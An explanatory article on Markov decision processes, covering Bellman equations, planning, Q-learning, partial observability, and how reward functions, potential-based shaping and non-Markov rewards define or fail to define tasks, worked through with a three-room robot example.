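# Markov decision processes and why a new task needs a new reward function

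## States, actions, transitions, rewards and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step a decision maker, called the agent, observes the current state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state that depends partly on the action and partly on chance. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s for problems such as maintaining factory machines. Ecologists, economists and telecommunications engineers have since adopted it, and it is the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves its behaviour by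 trying actions and observing the results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook that runs from first principles to language models that reason, covers MDPs in its second chapter, before any learning algorithm.

States, actions and transition probabilities describe what can happen, and the discount factor sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Only the reward function marks some outcomes as better than others, so a designer who wants the agent to do a different task in the same environment has to supply a different reward function. Part of what the agent learned under the old reward function is then no longer valid.

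### The parts of the model

For example, suppose a robot moves between three rooms in a row, with A on the left, B in the middle and C on the right. It has two actions, left and right. Each moves it one room in that direction, but moving into an end wall leaves it in place. At every step the robot receives a reward that depends on the room it occupies. In its first task, the reward is 1 in C and 0 in A and B. The discount factor is 0.9.

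A state describes the situation at one step. For this robot, the name of the room is enough. An action is one of the options open to the agent in that state, and it can be as low-level as setting a motor voltage or as high-level as choosing where to drive.

The transition probabilities, p(s′|s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and action, they add up to 1. In the three rooms, each probability is 0 or 1. For example, p(B|A, right) = 1, and p(A|A, left) = 1 because of the wall. Most environments are less predictable. *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of an online AI textbook, includes a worked example in which a "risky" upward move goes up with probability 0.8 and slips left or right with probability 0.1 each.

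Writing p(s′|s, a) assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. This is the Markov property, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. It is best understood as a requirement on the description of the state rather than on the world, since a designer can usually restore the property by adding information to the state. *Reinforcement Learning Problem* gives the example of a game in which an agent moves around 25 squares, collects a prize that may appear in one of four corners, and risks meeting monsters. A first encounter damages the agent, another encounter while it is damaged brings a penalty, and a repair station undoes the damage. The state must include the agent's square, whether the agent is damaged, and where the prize is (one of the four corners, or nowhere), which makes 25 × 2 × 5 = 250 states. Damage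 must be included because it affects what can happen next to an agent on a given square. Monsters can be left out because a monster's appearance at one moment carries no information about the next.

The reward function, r(s, a, s′), assigns a number to each step based on the starting state s, the action a and the next state s′. This is a Markov reward function because it too ignores earlier history. Authors often shorten it to r(s, a) by averaging over the possible next states. The robot's reward is simpler still, a function r(s) of only the room in which the robot begins the step.

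The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1. A run of the process produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35 to the return, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. If γ were 0, only the immediate reward would count. One technical reason for discounting is that it keeps the sum finite even when the process never ends, provided that rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. More intuitively, a discount of 0.9 can stand for a preference for early rewards or, as *Reinforcement Learning Problem* also has it, a 0.1 chance at every step that the agent leaves the game. In problems that are certain to end, such as a board game, γ can be set to 1.

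*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) writes the MDP as a list of these parts together with a distribution over starting states. It then defines a family of MDPs by letting r range over a set of reward functions while everything else stays fixed. The members of such a family share an environment, which here means the states, actions, transitions and discount, without the reward. (Many textbooks use the word more loosely and include the reward.) The task is what the designer wants done. The designer conveys it through the reward function, and can get that function wrong.

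### Policies, values and the Bellman equations

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either one action or a probability for each action, written π(a|s). It can depend on the current state alone because the Markov property guarantees that the past adds no information about the future once the current state is known. The robot has two actions in each of three rooms, so it has 2³ = 8 policies that involve no chance. With twenty rooms, it would have more than a million.

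Comparing policies requires a measure of how well each one does. The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. The function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return for an agent that starts in s, takes action a regardless of π, and then follows π.

Computing these values by adding up infinitely many rewards would be hopeless in general, but the return has a helpful structure. Take γ out of every term after the first and G becomes r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …), where the bracket is simply the return from the next state onward. Averaging over actions and next states gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

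Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γVπ(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the expected reward on this step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, so together they form a linear system with as many equations as unknowns. For γ below 1, the system has exactly one solution.

Under the policy "always right", the robot in C collects 1, bumps into the wall and stays in C, so V(C) = 1 + 0.9 × V(C), which gives V(C) = 10. In B it collects nothing and moves to C, so V(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. In A it collects nothing and moves to B, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Adding up the discounted rewards from A gives the same answer, since the robot receives 0, 0, and then 1 at every step, and those later rewards are worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

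Other policies do worse. "Always left" is worth 0 from A, 0 from B and 1 from C, where the robot collects a single reward as it leaves. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step gets about 2.54 from A, 3.10 from B and 4.36 from C. These values come from solving the three linear equations together.

To show that "always right" is the best policy of all, and not just better than these two, one needs the second Bellman equation, often called the optimality equation. Let V⋆(s) be the highest value that any policy achieves from s. An agent that acts optimally picks the best action now and goes on acting optimally afterwards, so the average over the policy's actions gives way to a maximum:

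V⋆(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV⋆(s′) ]

The version for state–action pairs is:

Q⋆(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

The maximum makes these equations nonlinear, but in a finite MDP with γ below 1 each still has a single solution. To test a candidate, put its values into the right-hand side and check that no action beats the one it recommends. With 8.1, 9 and 10 the results for the robot are:

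| Room | Reward | Left first, then optimal | Right first, then optimal | V⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| B | 0 | 7.29 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 9.1 | 10 | 10 |

Going right has the higher value in every row, so "always right" is optimal. Going left from A wastes a step against the wall, so its value is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Going left from C still earns the reward of 1 for that step but puts the robot in B, so its value is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. If the reward were for the room the robot enters instead of the room it starts the step in, the optimal values of A, B and C would be 9, 10 and 10, and the best policy would be the same.

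A finite MDP with discounting always has at least one policy that is best from every starting state. There may be several when actions tie, and they all share the same V⋆ and Q⋆. An agent with Q⋆ can simply take the action with the largest Q⋆ value in its current state, but an agent with only V⋆ has to look one step ahead, which also requires the transition probabilities and the reward function.

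### Planning when the transitions are known

If the transition probabilities and the reward function are known, a planner can compute a good policy without the agent taking any actions. Value iteration is the simplest method. It starts from arbitrary values, such as 0 for every state, and makes repeated passes through all the states, called sweeps. For each state, it computes the right-hand side of the optimality equation with the current values and stores the result as the state's new value. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to V⋆ from any starting point. When the values have nearly stopped changing, the planner obtains the policy by choosing, in each state, the action that attains the maximum in the optimality equation.

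For rooms A, B and C, the first sweep gives values of 0, 0 and 1, the second gives 0, 0.9 and 1.9, and the third gives 0.81, 1.71 and 2.71. The effect of the reward in C spreads left by one room per sweep. From the second sweep on, all three values are below the true ones by the same amount, 10 × 0.9ᵏ after k sweeps, and this error takes 66 sweeps to fall below 0.01. The policy settles after only two sweeps, when "right" already looks best in all three rooms even though the values are still far off. This is common because choosing an action depends only on which option is better, not on the exact values.

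Policy iteration uses the same fact. It starts with some policy, solves the linear equations for that policy's exact values, switches in every state to the action that looks best by those values, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round yields a policy at least as good as the last. If we start from the coin-tossing robot's policy, with values of 2.54, 3.10 and 4.36, the first round gives "always right", and no switch in the second round improves on it.

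Both methods find an optimal policy much faster than checking every policy, but they can still take too long when there are many states. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and a computer that updated a million of them per second would take roughly three million years to update each one once.

### Learning when the transitions are unknown

Often nobody can write down the transition probabilities, so the agent has to act to find out what its actions do. *Reinforcement Learning Problem* describes an agent that starts with only a list of states and a list of actions. In the monster game, it would have 250 unlabelled states and four actions. It would not know what damage is, or that visiting the repair station is worthwhile even though the visit itself brings no reward.

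One option is to estimate the transitions and rewards from experience and then plan with the estimates. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1989, does without the estimates. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. After every step, in which it took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in s′, it adjusts that one entry:

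new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The bracket is a one-sample version of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q⋆, using the transition that occurred instead of averaging over all possible transitions. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the sample. Suppose the robot's table is all zeros and α = 0.5. The robot goes right in C, receives 1 and stays in C, so Q(C, right) becomes 0.5. After a second such step it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.975. If the robot later goes right from B to C, it receives no reward, but Q(B, right) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.975, about 0.44, because Q(C, right) is already 0.975. The reward in C affects the values of earlier states much as it does in value iteration, but through one experience at a time.

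Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the Q table converges to Q⋆ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry shrink, but not too fast. The sum of these rates must be infinite, so that the agent can overcome any bad start, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience, and the cards are stacked in order with the latest on top. To take an action, the player goes down through the deck to a card with the right state and action, then tosses a coin that comes up heads with a probability equal to that card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state it records and continues with the cards beneath. On tails, the player keeps looking further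 down. The entries of the Q table are exactly the optimal values of this game, and as the deck grows, the game's probabilities approach those of the real environment.

The requirement to try everything is the hardest to meet in practice. A robot that starts in A with a table of zeros and breaks ties by going left will bump into the wall forever and never discover C. Learning agents therefore also explore, for example by usually taking the action that looks best but occasionally taking a random one. The theorem holds wherever the experience comes from, so the steps need not be consecutive, and the agent can learn about the best policy while following a different one.

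Watkins and Dayan also pointed out that Q-learning is closer to planning with an estimated model than it looks. If an agent replays its stored experiences through the update endlessly, it arrives at the optimal actions for the sample of the environment it has seen, just as it would by planning with estimated transitions.

The convergence guarantee holds when Q is stored in a table. For larger problems, such as playing video games from the pixels on the screen, researchers replace the table with a neural network that estimates Q for states not seen in training. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge without a table, and Bista lists the belief that the guarantee extends to neural networks as a common pitfall. In experiments, these systems often work well, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

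### When the agent sees only part of the state

A Markov decision process assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, but a robot with a poor camera may not. The usual extension is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Karl Johan Åström described in 1965. The environment still moves from state to state, but the agent receives only an observation, whose probability depends on the state and the agent's last action.

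The standard remedy is for the agent to keep a belief, a probability for each possible state, and revise it after every action and observation. Suppose the three-room robot cannot tell the rooms apart but can feel a bump when it hits a wall. At first it gives each room a probability of 1/3. It then moves right. If it feels a bump, it was in C and is still there. If it feels no bump, it started in A or B, so it is now in B or C with probability 1/2 each. After one more move to the right, it is certainly in C, whether or not it feels a bump.

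The belief sums up everything in the history that matters for the future, so it has the Markov property, and the problem can be treated as an ordinary MDP in which the states are beliefs and the reward is the average reward under the belief. All the equations above then apply, but even three rooms produce a continuum of possible beliefs. Exact solutions are impractical for most sizeable problems, and for some versions of the problem with no time limit, no algorithm can always find one. In practice, designers use approximations or treat the last few observations and actions as the state. The best action may also be one that earns no reward and only tells the agent where it is.

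How much the robot benefits from knowing which room it is in depends on the reward. In its first task, "always right" is optimal in every room, so a robot that cannot see does just as well. If the reward were in B, the best action would be right from A and left from C, so the robot would do better if it could tell those two rooms apart.

### Origins in operations research

The formalism grew out of the work of the mathematician Richard Bellman on what he named dynamic programming. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described its subject as decision processes with many stages, in which a handful of "state variables" determine the condition of a physical system and somebody has to make decisions at certain times. Three years later Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, a short paper for the RAND Corporation, studied this recurrence:

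fₙ(i) = max over q of [ bᵢ(q) + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(q) fₙ₋₁(j) ]

Here i is the state, q the decision, bᵢ(q) the immediate gain, aᵢⱼ(q) the probability of moving from i to j, and n the number of steps left. Apart from the notation, this is value iteration without a discount. (Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games already contained value iteration as a special case, but others took some time to notice.) Without a discount, the total grows with the number of steps, and Bellman proved that it grows at the same rate per step from every starting state if the states are sufficiently interlinked. For example, over n steps, for n of at least 2, the robot can collect n from C, n − 1 from B and n − 2 from A. Starting in A or B instead of C lowers the total by a fixed amount, but the rate is 1 in each case.

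The motivating problem was a machine with several sources of failure. The state recorded how many items the machine had produced since each source was last examined. At every stage the operator could continue production, inspect a part or replace it. Each choice had costs, and so did defective items and breakdowns. The aim was to minimize the expected cost per item.

Ronald Howard came to Markov decision processes through mail-order work for the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company. Howard (2002) recalled that this work made him suspect there might be a way to find the best policy directly, without value iteration. After about six months he had policy iteration, which he published in a book in 1960. Because the Sears work was proprietary, he had to present the method through artificial examples. In one, a taxi driver in three towns can cruise for passengers, wait at a cab stand or, in two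 of the towns, wait for a radio call. Howard later regretted that he couldn't use the real case, which he thought might have done more to spread the method's use.

Reinforcement learning began in the psychology of trial and error, not in the study of MDPs. According to *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019), the modern field evolved from work that Richard Sutton and his adviser Andrew Barto did in the early 1980s, and the two only later connected it to MDPs and adopted their vocabulary and notation. Watkins's thesis did much to join the two lines of work. The 2019 paper also explains that value functions in reinforcement learning normally have no time index because the field inherited the steady-state, infinite-horizon form of Bellman's equation.

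The reward was adopted along with the rest of the vocabulary, but its values now come from a different source. In Bellman's factory, the values were costs, which a firm could in principle take from its accounts. There are no such records for a robot in three rooms, so someone has to decide that room C is worth 1.

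## How a reward function defines a task

Without a reward function, the robot in the three rooms has no task. The probability p(B|A, right) = 1 means that moving right from A always leads to B, but it does not determine whether B is better than A. If the reward is 0 in every room, all eight policies have a return of 0 from every starting point, so a policy that keeps the robot moving into a wall forever is as good as any other.

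Placing a reward breaks the tie. With a reward of 1 in C, "always right" is best. If the designer moves the 1 to A, "always left" is best, and A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 8.1. With the 1 in B, both actions take the robot out of the room, so the best it can do is return every second step, which is worth about 5.26 from B and 4.74 from A or C. The rooms and the moves are the same in all three cases.

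In any MDP, the transition probabilities, the reward function and the discount factor determine which policies are best, because they are the only inputs to the optimality equation. If two tasks share an environment and a discount factor but have different best policies, their reward functions must differ. However, two different reward functions can have the same best policies.

A designer who can also choose the discount factor γ can change the best policy without changing the reward function. Suppose A gives a reward of 0.5 per step, B gives 0 and C gives 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot in A earns a discounted total of 5 by staying and 8.6 by walking through B to C and staying there. With γ = 0.4, it earns 0.83 by staying in A and 0.77 by walking to C. The best choice changes at γ = 0.5.

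This division between transitions and reward resembles David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) traces the idea from Hume through theories of rational choice to reinforcement learning. In the paper's chess example, the state records the position, whose turn it is and whether castling is still possible, while the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Swapping the 1 and the −1 produces a game with the same legal moves in which each player tries to lose.

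Amir and colleagues doubt that states and rewards are so cleanly separated in people and animals, because what a person or animal needs to notice depends on what it wants. Someone crossing a busy road watches the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi there looks for a free one. Designed agents have a similar problem. The robot's state records only which room it is in, so no reward function of that state can express "switch on the lamp in B" until the designer adds the lamp to the state. Tasks can differ in their reward functions alone only if the states already include what each task is about.

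### The reward hypothesis and "reward is enough"

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that a suitable reward exists for every goal. It treats "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. Much of the field takes this for granted, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions.

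"Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, makes a stronger claim. In a passage quoted in the lecture *On Tasks and Rewards*, it proposes that everything we call intelligence in an agent can be seen as serving a single end, "the maximisation of reward". Sutton's hypothesis is about how to describe goals, whereas this claim is about what intelligence is for and, by extension, how to produce it. Someone could accept that a reward function can describe any chemist's aim and still doubt that maximizing reward is a workable way to produce a chemist.

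Critics dispute the stronger claim for different reasons. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute that a single number suffices. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, object that an agent trained on one task's reward often struggles when a new task requires something the agent was never rewarded for. Their objection does not refute Sutton's hypothesis, because each new task could still have its own reward function.

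### The task and the reward that conveys it

Testing the reward hypothesis requires a description of the task that is not already a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. Alice must first decide what the task is, then convey it to Bob, who responds only to reward. Abel and colleagues treat the reward function as a way to convey the task, not as the task itself. Alice may know every detail of the environment and think of the task in those terms, while Bob has to discover the environment through his own actions.

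They also argue that a task can specify more than a best policy. In their example, a small grid has a goal square and a fire square, both of which end the run. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" determines the best behaviour, but not whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing still forever. Alice probably cares about that difference, especially if Bob learns imperfectly. They therefore let her define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of individual runs. A ranking of runs can express an instruction such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that get halfway within twenty".

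With tasks defined this way, the reward hypothesis becomes the precise claim that for every task and every environment, some reward function produces values that match Alice's ranking. Abel and colleagues tested this claim with theorems, as did Bowling, Martin and colleagues in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Because the task is separate from the reward function, a reward function can also be wrong. Alice can be clear about what she wants and still write a reward function that leads Bob to do something else, as designers of real systems have often found.

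### What a reward of 7 means

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" means nothing until it refers to a preference among ways of behaving. They compare a reward function to a sentence, which has a form and a meaning, and treat the numbers as part of the form.

In the three-room example, if the reward is 7 in C and 0 in the other rooms, the values of A, B and C become 56.7, 63 and 70, and "always right" is the best policy, as it was when the reward in C was 1. If the reward is 7 in all three rooms, every policy has a value of 70, and the robot has no reason to prefer one room to another.

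The proportions between rewards matter. Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman and others on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Suppose a household robot loses 1 for each dropped fork and 5 for each scuffed wall. Leaving discounting aside, it will drop four forks to avoid one scuff, but not six. Penalties of 10 and 50 would lead to the same choices, but with penalties of 1 and 3 the robot would scuff the wall rather than drop four forks.

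Abel and Ho connect this to a classic result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, they determine a utility for each outcome, but only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ in the same way.

Both kinds of change also apply to the robot's rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative multiplier reverses the ranking, so with a reward of −1 in C, the robot should keep out of C. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises every return by 10, so the values under "always right" become 18.1, 19 and 20.

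The added constant is harmless only because the robot's run never ends, so every policy collects it equally often. Suppose instead the run ends when the robot enters C, with a reward of 1 for that last move and 0 for every other move. From B, the robot should go right, for a return of 1. If we add 0.2 to the reward for every step, entering C from B earns 1.2, but staying out of C forever earns 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the best policy is never to finish. Any constant above 1/9 has this effect.

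Adding a negative constant to the reward at each step can instead make the robot enter a state it should avoid. If entering C gives a reward of −1 instead of 1, the robot should stay out. But with another −0.2 at each step, staying out gives a total of −2, while entering C from B gives −1.2. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions that language models generate, also warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs or delay the end.

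### Guiding the agent without changing the task

Besides defining the task, a reward function can help the agent learn it, which gives designers a practical reason to look for harmless changes. Jonathan Sorg, whom Abel and colleagues cite for the distinction between these two roles, called rewards that help the agent learn "bread crumbs." In three rooms, a robot soon stumbles on C. In a row of a thousand rooms with a reward only in the last one, a robot that starts in the first room and moves at random needs about a million steps on average to reach it, and until then it gets no reward to learn from. Reward shaping adds rewards along the way. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classical form, in which the added rewards speed up learning but the result is still judged by the original objective.

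One obvious way to lead the robot to C is to reward progress, with a bonus of 2 for every move right into another room, on top of the 1 it receives in C. But with this bonus, the best policy is to keep leaving C. A robot that shuttles between C and B collects 1 each time it leaves C and 2 each time it returns, which is worth 14.7 from C, while staying in C is still worth 10.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. According to their account, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the agent received a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and no penalty when it headed away. As a result, it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

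Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which typically expresses how promising the state looks. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to higher potential usually earns a bonus, and the move back incurs a charge. With potentials of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the additions are:

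| Move | Original reward | Plain bonus | Potential-based addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left into the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B to C | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| C to B | 1 | 0 | −1.1 |
| C, right into the wall | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Under "always right", the robot in C now gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 at every step, so C is worth 8. B is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8, and A is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.1. These are the old values of A, B and C (8.1, 9 and 10) minus their potentials (0, 1 and 2). Starting from C, shuttling between C and B is worth only 3.26, and "always right" is still the best policy.

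The reason appears when one adds up the extra rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once at the same power of γ, so these terms cancel and the remainder depends only on the starting state. This shaping therefore adds the same constant to all returns from a given state, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's result allows, but spreads it over the steps in a way that can help a learner. Klassen points out that shaping subtracts Φ from the value of every policy, not only the best one, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

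Even a misleading potential leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With potentials of 2, 1 and 0, which encourage the robot to move away from C, "always right" is worth 6.1, 8 and 10 and is still optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this property. A language model that can process images supplies the potential, and its mistakes may slow learning but do not change the ranking.

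Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive scaling, no other form of added reward is safe in every environment. A particular bonus may still be safe in a particular environment. In the three rooms, the plain bonus for moving right is safe if it is below 1, because shuttling then earns less than staying. But a designer has to know the transitions and the original reward to find that limit, and could use them to compute the best policy directly.

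### When the run ends

If a run stops after N steps, the cancellation leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), where s_N is the final state. The first term depends on where the agent ends up, so it can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. For any γ above 10/99, the second ending has the higher shaped reward. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in any state that ends the run.

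The same rule explains why a constant bonus of 0.2 made the robot stay out of C when entering C ends the run, and how to correct the bonus. A constant bonus is potential-based shaping with the same potential everywhere. For a bonus of 0.2 and γ = 0.9, that potential is −2, since 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. But the final state must have a potential of 0, so the bonus on the last step should be 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 0.2. With that correction, entering C from B is worth 1 + 2 = 3 and staying out forever is worth 2. Both are 2 more than without the bonus, so the robot should again enter C.

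### The same task can be easier or harder to learn

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the task, but it does affect learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose table starts at the potentials. The extra rewards therefore act as a first guess at the values, which experience then corrects. Suppose the robot moves from B to C with a learning rate of 0.5. With shaping and a table of zeros, Q(B, right) rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Without shaping, but with a table that starts at 0, 1 and 2 for the three rooms, it rises from 1 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.4, which is also an increase of 0.4.

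The best guess for the potentials is the optimal values, which are 8.1 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. Every move right then has a total reward of exactly 0, and every move left has a negative one: −0.81 from A, −1.71 from B and −1.9 from C. The robot no longer has to look ahead, because each mistake immediately gives it a negative reward. However, a designer who had these potentials would already have solved the problem.

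Even adding the same constant to all the potentials can change what a robot learns. The robot in the earlier example starts in A with a table of zeros, never explores and breaks ties by going left. With potentials of 0, 1 and 2, bumping into the wall earns nothing, so the robot still never leaves A. With potentials of 1, 2 and 3, a bump earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, so left looks worse than right and the robot goes right. With −2, −1 and 0, a bump earns 0.2, so the robot learns to prefer going left into the wall. The best policy is "always right" in all three cases.

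Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured such effects in a neural-network agent that saw only nearby squares and had to cross a nine-by-nine grid to a goal. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap blocked the way, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. They compared no shaping with shaping from two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest safe path. They also tried a plain bonus that rewarded reductions in straight-line distance but did not penalize retreat. In all 20 runs with the plain bonus, the agent went round in loops and did not learn to reach the goal.

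On the lava task with the wider of two fields of view, the success rate averaged over training was 0.84 with the shortest-path potential, 0.56 without shaping and 0.45 with the straight-line potential. With ten runs per condition, the last two figures are too close to tell apart. The straight-line potential also raised early deaths in lava from 23% of training runs to 53%. Because the potentials were negative and the final state had to have a potential of zero, a step into lava halfway to the goal earned an extra 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The extra rewards add up to the same total over a whole run whether or not the agent dies, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this.

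The shortest-path potential did not reliably help either. On an easier task with a wall instead of lava and a narrower view, the agent never learned in three of ten runs with this potential, but it learned in all ten runs without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the negative potential was rewarding the agent for standing still, like the robot at the wall in A. They raised the potential by a constant to penalize standing still, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

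## Tasks that no reward function can express

Abel and colleagues proved that their precise version of the reward hypothesis is false for Markov reward functions. For each of their three ways of describing a task, there are cases where no such function produces values that match the task.

The test for whether a reward function matches a task depends on how the task is described. If the description is a set of acceptable policies, they must all have the same value from the starting state, and every other policy must have a lower value. If it is a ranking of policies, their values from the starting state must follow the ranking. If it is a ranking of runs of a fixed length, the runs' discounted returns must follow the ranking. The policies are deterministic, so each one always chooses the same action in a given state.

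### Two rooms and two buttons

The simplest counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. A robot starts in room X and alternates between rooms X and Y, whatever it does. In each room it presses a red or a blue button. It may press red in X and blue in Y, or the reverse, but it may not press the same colour in both rooms.

The robot is in X at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in Y at the steps between, so the value of any policy is

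V = [ r(X, button in X) + γ r(Y, button in Y) ] / (1 − γ²)

There are four rewards in all, one for each button in each room. If we add the values of the two acceptable policies, each of the four appears once. The same is true of the two unacceptable policies. Whatever the rewards are, therefore:

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

If the two acceptable policies share the highest value v, the right-hand side must equal 2v. Neither of its terms can exceed v, so both equal v, and all four policies tie. Even if the acceptable policies have different values, they cannot both have higher values than the unacceptable ones, because the left-hand side would then be larger than the right. The same sum rules out the matching ranking of two-step runs.

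If the buttons also affected where the robot went, the equation would no longer hold, but still no reward function could express the task. A policy with the highest value takes only best actions in the states it reaches. If both acceptable policies reach both rooms, both buttons are best in both rooms, and pressing red everywhere is just as good. If one of them never reaches Y, it ties with the unacceptable policy that differs from it only in Y. Abel and colleagues conclude that changing the discount factor or the transitions would not make this task expressible.

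For the same reason, no reward function can express the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. If a reward function made all four optimal from every square, every direction would be an optimal move in every square, and a robot that zigzagged would do equally well.

A less interesting counterexample involves states that the robot never visits. Suppose the robot that moves between rooms A, B and C starts in C, and the designer accepts only "always right". A policy that goes right in B and C but left in A has the same value from C, because the robot never reaches A. Bowling and colleagues do not count this against reward functions, because the two policies produce identical behaviour and a preference between them does not concern anything that happens.

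The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that every environment contains one. Abel and Ho restate it informally as holding for any finite environment. This is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others conveys any set of acceptable policies.

### Adding memory to the state

The two-button task becomes easy to express if the state includes the last button the robot pressed. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour and 0 for pressing the same one. Both acceptable policies earn 1 at every step after the first, and both unacceptable ones earn nothing. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple procedure for constructing such states.

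Many everyday tasks need such a memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should be rewarded for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and not yet received it. Another agent should be rewarded for serving food only if it has washed its hands and touched nothing dirty since. If the state describes only the present moment, these rewards are not Markov, and an agent that treats them as Markov will behave suboptimally. The paper's algorithms let an agent learn from experience which facts about the past it has to track, without being told the conditions for the reward.

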